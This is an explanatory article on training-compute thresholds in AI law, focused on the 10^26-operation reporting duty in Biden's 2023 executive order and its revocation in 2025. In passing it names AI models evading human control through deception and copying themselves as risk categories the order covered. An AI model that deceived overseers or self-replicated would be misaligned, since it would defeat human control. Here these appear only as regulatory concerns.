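# Compute thresholds in frontier AI law, and the end of the US federal threshold in 2025

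## What training compute is and why laws count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023 several governments have used this number to decide which AI developers owe special safety duties. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The threshold is 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26, ten times as many, in California's law on the most advanced ("frontier") models. The United States also had a federal threshold of 10^26, which President Biden created by executive order in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

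### What the number covers

An AI model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that a computer adjusts during training to improve the model's outputs. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, defines a floating-point operation, or FLOP, as one basic calculation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the number of these operations used in training.

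Speed is a different quantity from training compute and is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip capable of 312 trillion operations a second. Over a week it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Ten thousand of these chips, running continuously, would need about a year to reach 10^26. Twenty thousand would need about six months, but the training compute would be the same. The two quantities are easy to confuse in legal texts because the 2023 executive order used both, setting one threshold of 10^26 operations for a model and another in operations per second for a computing cluster.

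Training happens in stages. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and post-training, the paper's term for any training outside pre-training. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and improves skills such as coding. In recent models, much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts.

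Whether a law counted post-training compute used to matter little. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) at around 1% of pre-training compute, and at 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning used so little compute and partly because many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, and each would have to measure again. The first reason has weakened. According to the research group Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act, but other stages have since become more important. Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe the leading laboratories as intent on increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning.

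Inference compute is what a finished model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task. Compute thresholds do not count the inference compute that customers use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can get better results from a model by giving it more inference compute, so training compute is now a less complete measure of what the model can do.

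### Estimating it from the size of the model

The usual estimate is one short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. If the developer trains the model on the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter when the model trains on one token, as set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, the token goes through the model and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, takes about twice as many, adding 4 more. The count leaves out the operations that relate each token to the others around it, because they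 add little unless the stretches of text are very long for the size of the model.

Many current models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Only these active parameters are used in the arithmetic, so *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data that estimates compute for 13 smaller models, counts only them in N. It estimates that training a model with 8 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the European threshold.

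Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to check the formula. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 operations, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25. This is well above the European threshold and well below the American one.

Leading developers now rarely publish such numbers, so a hypothetical model makes it easier to compare the laws. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then adds reinforcement learning that takes another 5 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The model crosses 10^25 a sixth of the way through pre-training, but it crosses 10^26 only if the law counts reinforcement learning.

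The figure for reinforcement learning here is an assumption, because the formula does not apply directly. The model first generates attempts, which takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and then learns from some of them, which takes the full 6. The total depends on how many attempts the developer discards.

### Estimating it from the chips

The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak they reached. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50% utilisation as typical for large training runs.

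The training compute of Llama 3.1 405B can also be estimated from the hours its chips ran. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with Meta's figures for the whole model family, lists 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip for the 405B model. The H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format Meta used, and Meta's engineers reached between 380 and 430 trillion. At 400 trillion, the total is about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17% more than the formula gives.

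About half of that gap comes from operations the formula omits. NVIDIA estimates that training this model on a sequence of 8,192 tokens takes 2.17 × 10^16 operations, 9% more than 6 × N × D gives. The rest may be chip time that didn't contribute to training. Meta logged more than 400 interruptions to the training, and faulty chips were the most common cause.

The 17% disagreement is small because Meta disclosed so much. Outsiders usually have to guess utilisation. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI assumed 15 to 35% for pre-training and only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, where generating attempts uses the chips less efficiently. Outsiders may also have to guess the number format. The H100's peak doubles to 1,979 trillion operations per second in a coarser 8-bit format, so guessing the wrong format doubles or halves the estimate. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's size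 and data, but where a developer has published almost nothing, it sometimes infers compute from test scores. It treats its best-documented entries as accurate to within a factor of 3, the next grade to within 10, and the speculative ones, including GPT-4, to within about 31. The Californian threshold is only ten times the European one, so an outside estimate of a secretive developer's model often cannot settle which side of a threshold the model is on.

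Experts also don't fully agree on what belongs in the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies only two earlier sets of public guidelines. One is the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The other is a draft from the European Commission, which has since adopted official counting rules for the EU. One disputed item is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Practical Principles* agrees with the Commission that the teacher's compute should count.

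### Why lawmakers chose this measure

Regulators often use thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, for example, face closer supervision. Because risk rises gradually, some cases will be misclassified under any threshold.

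A legislature could base an AI threshold on the developer (its number of staff, for example), the resources used to make the model, the model's performance in tests, or its number of users. Training compute is a measure of resources. It has a practical advantage over tests and user numbers because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before starting it, but can't test the model until it exists or count its users until it is released. Meta first fixed its budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, then trained small models on between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated from the results to choose the size of the large model. A duty to guard a model against theft during training needs a trigger that can be estimated in advance, because the developer has to know beforehand that the duty applies.

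After training, a model's operation count is hard to dispute, at least for someone who can see the records. It can be calculated from the model's size and data and checked against chip logs, whereas a test score depends on the choice of test and how hard the testers try. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, since a developer using a given method cannot cut it without weakening the model, and that a cloud company could confirm a customer's usage without seeing the model. Such outside confirmation is still mostly theoretical. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU Act and the 2023 US order both relied on figures the developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

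Training with more compute also costs more, so a threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 operations cost about 7 million dollars in chip rental and a run of 10^26 about 70 million, leaving out staff and earlier experiments. These estimates are low, because at the speed Meta actually got from its chips, the larger run would cost about 125 million dollars at the same rental price of 1.80 dollars an hour. Either way, university groups and most start-ups are far below the threshold. However, the amount of computing a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches developers with smaller budgets.

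Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on general measures of company size, which a law might use to exempt small companies. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed that a small organisation can build a highly influential model. A giant firm in another industry, meanwhile, may only be trying AI out.

Brundage and colleagues say such proxies are popular because they are easier to administer and explain than capability measures, and because companies can predict whether a rule will cover them. But compute does not measure danger, and how well it identifies the models that matter is contested. Heim and Koessler themselves call it a crude proxy. Like Bommasani and colleagues, they recommend using it as a first filter to bring a model to a regulator's attention, then examining the model more closely to decide what precautions it needs. The Frontier Model Forum treats compute as a stand-in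 until better measures of capability mature.

A threshold used as a filter does not limit how large a model may be. A developer in California may train past 10^26 operations without permission, but must then make certain disclosures to the state and take certain precautions. US rules on investment in China do use a compute figure in a prohibition, but they prohibit the American investor's transaction, not the training. Caps on training compute, including chips that would halt at a set number of operations, exist only as proposals in the literature that Ansari surveys.

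### In force, enacted, proposed or voluntary

News coverage often fails to distinguish between rules with very different legal force. California's law has bound developers since January 2026, and the EU's provisions on the largest general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

A rule can also be enacted before its duties begin. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 2027. As of December 2026, developers have good reason to prepare for the act, but they cannot yet violate it.

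A proposed rule has no legal force and may never gain it. Arizona's HB 4098, a bill with its own compute threshold of 10^26, was a proposal when Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn wrote about it in 2026.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. No statute requires developers to allow this testing.

The 2023 federal order was in force for almost fifteen months but has not been binding since January 2025.

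## The 2023 executive order: reporting above 10^26 operations

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assigned agencies work on subjects from housing to cyber defence. Its compute thresholds are all in section 4.2. An executive order instructs federal officials, not companies, so Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to impose the reporting duties.

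### Which models and clusters it covered

The duties applied to any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching them.

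A developer cannot apply much of that definition until the model has been built and tested. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to set and update technical conditions, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary set them, three interim figures applied.

| What the figure covered | Interim figure | Further condition |
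|---|---|---|
| Any AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training | None |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | None |
| A computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI | Machines in a single data centre, connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second |

Commerce proposed permanent conditions in 2024 but never adopted them, so the interim figures were the only ones that ever applied. The interim clause covered "any model" above those figures, so a developer had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

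All three figures include integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones. Otherwise, a developer could have done part of the training in integer arithmetic and left it out of the total. However, Section 4.2 did not say which stages of training to count. The order covered a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which most naturally means all of its training. On that reading, the hypothetical model from the previous section would have been over the threshold because of its large share of reinforcement learning. A developer who counted only pre-training would have put it below the threshold.

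The threshold for models trained on biological sequences was a thousandth of the general one. The order gave no reason for the difference, but a witness before Canada's parliament, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, said it was lower because such models need less computing power to learn how to make a bioweapon.

The cluster threshold was a speed, so it translates into a number of chips. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm analysis, uses a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for NVIDIA's H100. At that speed, a cluster needed about 50,500 chips to reach the threshold. In the number format Meta used for Llama 3.1, the H100's peak is half as fast, so a cluster needed about 101,000. The order did not say which format to use. A cluster at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at its theoretical maximum, or in about a month at a realistic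 40% utilisation. The networking condition excluded machines that could not exchange data fast enough to work together on one large training run.

Some news coverage reported the model threshold as a speed instead of a total number of operations. CIO Dive, a trade publication, and the Associated Press both gave it as 10^26 operations per second, which would be a million times the speed in the order's cluster threshold.

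### What companies had to report

A company above the model threshold had to report to the government, on an ongoing basis, any current or planned work on training, developing or producing such a model, including how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and who held the model's weights, and how it protected them. Weights are the trained parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

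The remaining item was the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to find a system's flaws and dangerous behaviours. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidance for these tests. In the meantime companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had already done in four areas:

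- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication, meaning that a model copies or spreads itself

Companies also had to describe what they had done to reduce the risks they found. But the interim clause covered only tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had run no tests had no results to report.

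Section 4.2 did not require government approval for training or release, and it set no penalty for a company that failed to report. CIO Dive reported that a senior official told reporters the White House had not considered restrictions, such as removal from the market, for systems already available to the public.

The duty for clusters required fewer details but covered more kinds of owner. Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above the threshold had to report its existence, location and total computing power, including data centre operators that trained no models of their own.

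Section 4.2 used 10^26 a second time, for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden told Commerce to propose regulations requiring these companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a model qualified if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. This part of the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use during declared national emergencies, while the reporting requirement for American developers relied on a different law.

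### Why the order used the Defense Production Act

Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to report safety information, so Biden needed an existing statute that let the government demand it. Section 4.2 relied mainly on the Defense Production Act, as the law firm Covington explained in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023).

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, in response to the Korean War. According to CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a guide from a Georgetown University research centre, Title I lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and allocate supplies, Title III provides incentives for production, and Title VII contains various other tools. An opinion article in The Hill says presidents have traditionally used the act to make manufacturers fill certain government orders first,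 or to offer loans and purchase commitments so that factories would expand. Collecting the results of safety tests on AI models is very different from both of these uses.

Biden used the power to gather information in Title VII of the Defense Production Act, not the act's powers to command production, as Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out. The order tied that power to supply by giving its purpose as "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". On this reading, the government needs to know whether the supply of AI is trustworthy and secure against theft, because the armed forces and the operators of critical infrastructure may come to depend on it.

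The act's definition of national defence supports this argument because it includes homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" as well as military production. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, which is critical of the order, quotes the definition in full.

In January 2024, days before the first major deadlines, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were campaigning against the reporting requirement, according to a Politico story carried in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). In February, the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to the Commerce Secretary, arguing that the Defense Production Act lets the government promote and prioritise production, but not act as gatekeeper for a new technology.

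Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, took up their letter when she chaired a House hearing in March, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). She said the use of the act appeared to be overreach and, "quite frankly, illegal". Her main argument was that the act gives the president extraordinary powers in wartime or a national emergency, but the country was not at war, and the new powers had no natural end because AI is not going away. She also worried that a government file on the leading models and computing sites could become a target list for foreign spies, a point she took from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution.

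Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the same hearing that the order had turned a law for encouraging production into one for curtailing innovation.

The administration answered that the national security threat from AI justified using the Defense Production Act. At the hearing, Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that the order balanced innovation with equity. He quoted praise for the order from witnesses whom Republicans had invited to an earlier hearing. His opening statement did not address the act.

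In a December 2024 talk, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, explained more fully why the government lacked information. He said the Defense Department had paid for much of the early work on nuclear technology, space, radar and the internet, so officials understood these technologies and could shape them. Private companies pay for frontier AI, and many in government understand it less well. Buchanan called the administration's approach, including the order, "a light touch".

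That is a good reason for wanting the reports, but it does not show that Congress had authorised them. The defenders' best legal argument was that the statute's definition was broad. The critics exaggerated the burden. Mace said that developers had to notify the government if they were "even considering" new AI systems, but the duty applied only to models above the thresholds. "Gatekeeper" was also inaccurate, because the agency could demand a report but could not refuse permission. The critics' objection about the purpose of the act was stronger, because a company's tests for bioweapon risk provide little information about how much AI the country can produce.

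The Federation of American Scientists warned in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* that courts might strike down this use of the act, but the order ended before any did. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later threatened to use the act against the AI company Anthropic, probably under Title I, Lawfare noted that Biden's order, though no longer in force, made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI at all.

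### How 10^26 was chosen

When the White House announced the order, a senior official said that, to their knowledge, the threshold would not cover any system then on the market and was meant for the next generation of models. According to MeriTalk's *White House Acting Aggressively to Fulfill AI EO*, the official added that it would not cover systems trained by graduate students or even professors.

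Many figures would have met both aims, including 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn observe that neither the American nor the European regulators explained their choice of threshold.

The 10^26 figure had appeared in print before the order. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper from July of that year, suggests that one simple way to define potentially dangerous models is to include any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP. The case for this approach is that more compute tends to bring broader and deeper capabilities, and that a developer who can afford so much compute can probably afford to comply. The paper also suggests that an initial blanket exemption could apply below 10^26, so that small and academic developers would know they were not covered. A footnote puts the cost of such a training run at nearly $100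 million or more in compute alone.

The paper did not present this as a firm recommendation. It noted that no broadly capable model yet seemed dangerous enough to base a threshold on. Because better algorithms would let developers get more from the same compute, it also suggested a threshold that would fall automatically as models improved on standard tests. Biden's order instead set a fixed number that the Secretary of Commerce could revise.

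*Frontier AI Regulation* also pointed out that a developer could publish a model just below the threshold, and someone else could then train it further and push the total over. Section 4.2 did not solve this problem. The paper's possible remedy was minimal rules for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

The only evidence here that the order's drafters took 10^26 from this paper is that the numbers match. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had played a key part in drafting the order, a story summarised in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). The following September, Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, pressed RAND about its role in a hostile letter. He cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had supplied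 "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. He added that the order contained all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony to Congress. RAND's spokesperson had described its work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz's letter does not mention 10^26, so it does not show that RAND proposed the number.

Outside estimates are consistent with the officials' statement that no existing model was over the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. But this estimate is speculative, so it cannot by itself rule out that GPT-4 was above 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B, which was released in 2024 and is much better documented, was still well below the threshold.

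Cost may also have influenced the choice of threshold, though this is an inference. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in March 2024 that probably very few American companies had spent 100 million dollars on a single training run, while many had spent more than 10 million. Those sums correspond roughly to 10^26 and 10^25 operations. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) predicted that the European threshold would therefore catch far more companies than its drafters had expected. The American threshold would reach only a handful, as the White House said it wanted.

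People who had drafted such rules accepted that they were an imperfect starting point, according to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 Associated Press story. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, said there was general consensus that compute was about the best measure available. But Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for using it as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, thought the measure had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete because developers were getting more out of smaller models.

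### What happened while the order stood

On January 29, 2024, the day after the 90-day deadline, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report information, especially safety test results, to the Commerce Department. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) predicted in the week after the signing that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would be among the companies required to disclose, but it does not establish which companies received requests.

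The reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that also runs export controls. The Federation of American Scientists doubted that the bureau could do much with them, because its job was to receive reports of dangerous capabilities, and it had neither the assignment nor enough resources to coordinate the government's response. Buchanan was more positive in his December 2024 talk, saying that the administration had completed everything the order required on time.

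The government was also learning about new models through voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST. The companies were giving the institute access to models before release. Buchanan stressed that the institute had no power to bind anyone. Its staff could still test a model themselves, whereas section 4.2 gave Commerce only the company's own account of its tests.

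It is unclear whether any model crossed 10^26 operations while the order was in force. The Associated Press looked at the question in 2024, when California's legislature was considering a bill to cover models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train. KSL reported that no publicly available model met both conditions, although some companies had probably started to build one. The federal order already covered those companies, because the duty to report began when a company planned the training. One of them could have passed 10^26 in the order's last months without releasing the model, and its reports would have gone to the government, not the public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in an order published in the Federal Register (2025) he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it.

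## How the federal reporting threshold ended in January 2025

The federal threshold ended on January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. By then the Commerce Department had collected reports from AI developers, but it had not finalized its proposed regulation to make reporting permanent.

### The proposal of September 2024

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security first demanded the reports on January 26, 2024, through a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to. The survey was a single request, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis", so in September 2024 the bureau proposed a regulation in the Federal Register (2024) that would have added quarterly reports.

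The proposal kept the order's two main figures but changed some of the conditions around them.

| | Interim terms in the 2023 order | Proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI models in general | Trained using more than 10^26 operations | A training run using more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
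| Speed of a computing cluster | More than 10^20 operations per second | The same, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second, within a single data centre | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no single-site condition |

Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. It doubles the top speed NVIDIA advertises for the H100, so counting it would have halved the number of chips needed to reach the threshold. The bureau still did not say which number format to use, so the number of H100s needed remained uncertain by a factor of two.

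The bureau counted multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third as two operations, the same convention as in the formula C = 6 × N × D. It also counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, along with pre-training, which the order had not addressed. But the threshold applied to a "training run", which the bureau defined as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and this left unclear whether separate stages counted as one run. The hypothetical model from the first section used 6 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. Its developer would have had to report it if the two stages made up one run, but not if they were separate runs, since each was below the threshold. The same question would have arisen whenever a company further trained another developer's published model.

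The reporting duty would have covered American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including the foreign branches of American companies, as well as anyone located in the United States. Foreign developers working abroad would not have had to report.

By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a developer would have had to email the bureau about any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer. The developer would have had 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and 7 days to respond to requests for clarification. A developer that dropped below the thresholds would still have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

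The questions had to cover the training plans, model weights and red-teaming results listed in the order, plus anything else about the model's safety and reliability or about national security risks. The bureau could also ask about other subjects, so a company could not know in advance how much it would have to disclose.

The bureau had run a mandatory survey eight months earlier, but its published estimate was still that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the expense would be small for a company that can spend $100 million on a training run.

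The proposal also justified using the Defense Production Act much more fully than the order did. Section 705 of the act lets the government collect information, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The bureau noted that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI, and argued that they would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them.

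This partly answers the critics who said that safety tests had nothing to do with production, because an army cannot use a model that behaves unpredictably. It works less well for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The bureau said the results would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counteract such dangers, but that is very different from measuring how much a factory can produce.

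The public had until October 11 to comment. The bureau asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store such sensitive information. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, wrote on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, and objected to setting a compute threshold at any level.

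The bureau never finalized its proposed rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November, after Trump had won the election and two months before he took office.

### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Federal Register, 2025). Section 2 revokes 78 orders and memoranda, on subjects including COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and sanctions in the West Bank. Item (ggg) identifies Biden's AI order only by number, date and title. The revocation covers the whole order, including the parts unrelated to compute.

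On January 23 Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The January 20 order had already ended the threshold. Section 5 of the second order describes Biden's order as already revoked, and the official note in the US Code attributes the revocation to section 2(ggg) of the January 20 order. The two orders are easy to confuse because the opening section of the second says that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". The full text of Executive Order 14179 is on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces parts of the US Code with their official notes.

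The second order dealt with the actions agencies had taken under Biden's order. The first had already required the president's domestic and economic policy directors to review such actions for all 78 items. Section 5 of the second assigned the AI review to the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. They had to examine every policy, regulation and other action, and identify any that might hinder American "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. Where that would take time, agencies had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

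A proposed regulation needed none of this. It had never bound anyone, so the bureau could simply leave it unfinished.

### Why one signature was enough

A president can revoke an earlier president's executive order without asking Congress or consulting the public. The 10^26 threshold existed only in Biden's order and in what Commerce did to carry it out, so revoking the order left the threshold without legal support.

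If Congress had put the threshold in a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reports that the Biden administration was also considering legislation in January 2024. However, Congress did not pass a law containing the reporting duty.

A final regulation would have given the reporting requirement some protection, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons before repealing one, and companies must comply until the repeal is final. The instruction to grant exemptions in the meantime shows that the White House expected some of Biden's AI measures to take longer to undo.

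But the protection probably would not have lasted. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent regulation by simple majority if the president signs the measure. A rule that the bureau finished in Biden's last months would have been recent enough, and Republicans controlled both chambers.

### The reasons for repeal

The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The two orders of January 2025 gave equally general reasons. The opening section of the first criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI. The second says that existing AI policies are barriers to innovation and that the country needs AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Neither order mentions the 10^26 threshold, the reporting duty or the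 Defense Production Act.

The critics' more specific complaints were about the burden on companies, compute as a measure of risk, and the use of the Defense Production Act. These complaints may well have influenced Trump's advisers, but they do not appear in the orders as reasons for the repeal.

The argument about the Defense Production Act is an especially doubtful explanation, because Trump's administration has kept finding new uses for the act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes how Trump invoked it to increase mineral production in 2025 and for several energy projects in 2026. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises both parties for this habit. It calls the act a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention that relies on an ever-expanding definition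 of national defence. An administration that shared this objection would presumably have used the act less.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its proposal, it said the reports would help ensure that AI systems were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries. It called this imperative for national defence and America's technological leadership. National security and leadership are also goals of Trump's second order. The disagreement over keeping the reports is about whether telling the government about a model before its release slows a developer enough to matter. By the bureau's figures, the paperwork would not, though a company might reasonably have worried more about leaks, or about officials using the reports to justify stricter rules later.

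### What ended and what continued

The instruction for Commerce to collect reports ended on January 20, along with all three interim thresholds and the instruction about foreign customers of American cloud companies. From that day, no federal rule required a developer to tell the government that it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A separate export rule that also used a compute figure remained until Commerce withdrew it in May 2025.

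The government kept the answers to the 2024 survey. Neither of Trump's orders required Commerce to destroy or return them. They are confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, not Biden's order, so they stayed confidential after the order was revoked. The act forbids officials from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. This protects the companies but prevents outsiders from checking what, or how much, the government learned from about a year of compulsory reporting.

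The voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the AI Safety Institute did not depend on the reporting duty. Neither order mentions the agreements or the institute, which continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the government could no longer require a report from a company that declined to take part in testing.

### Whether the power could be used again

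Trump revoked the threshold, so it is wrong to say that it lapsed. A law lapses when it reaches an expiry date and nobody renews it. Biden's order had no expiry date and would have stayed in force if Trump had done nothing.

The Defense Production Act has an expiry date, and it lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent provisions, and the information power that Biden used is not among them. So even if Trump had kept the order, the government would have gone several weeks that autumn without its main legal basis for demanding reports.

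Congress has since extended the act in short steps. A law passed in November 2025 extended it to January 2026, and the annual defence act then extended it to September 30. The latest extension, section 2004 of a budget law, moves the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed that law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

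As of December 5, 2026, the power is still in force but will expire in six days unless Congress acts. A bill to extend the act to September 2031 passed a House committee by 41 votes to 0 in April, but had no Senate counterpart by August. Congress may instead pass another short extension. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), a law firm's guide to the year-end deadlines, predicts either a large package of bills or more temporary measures.

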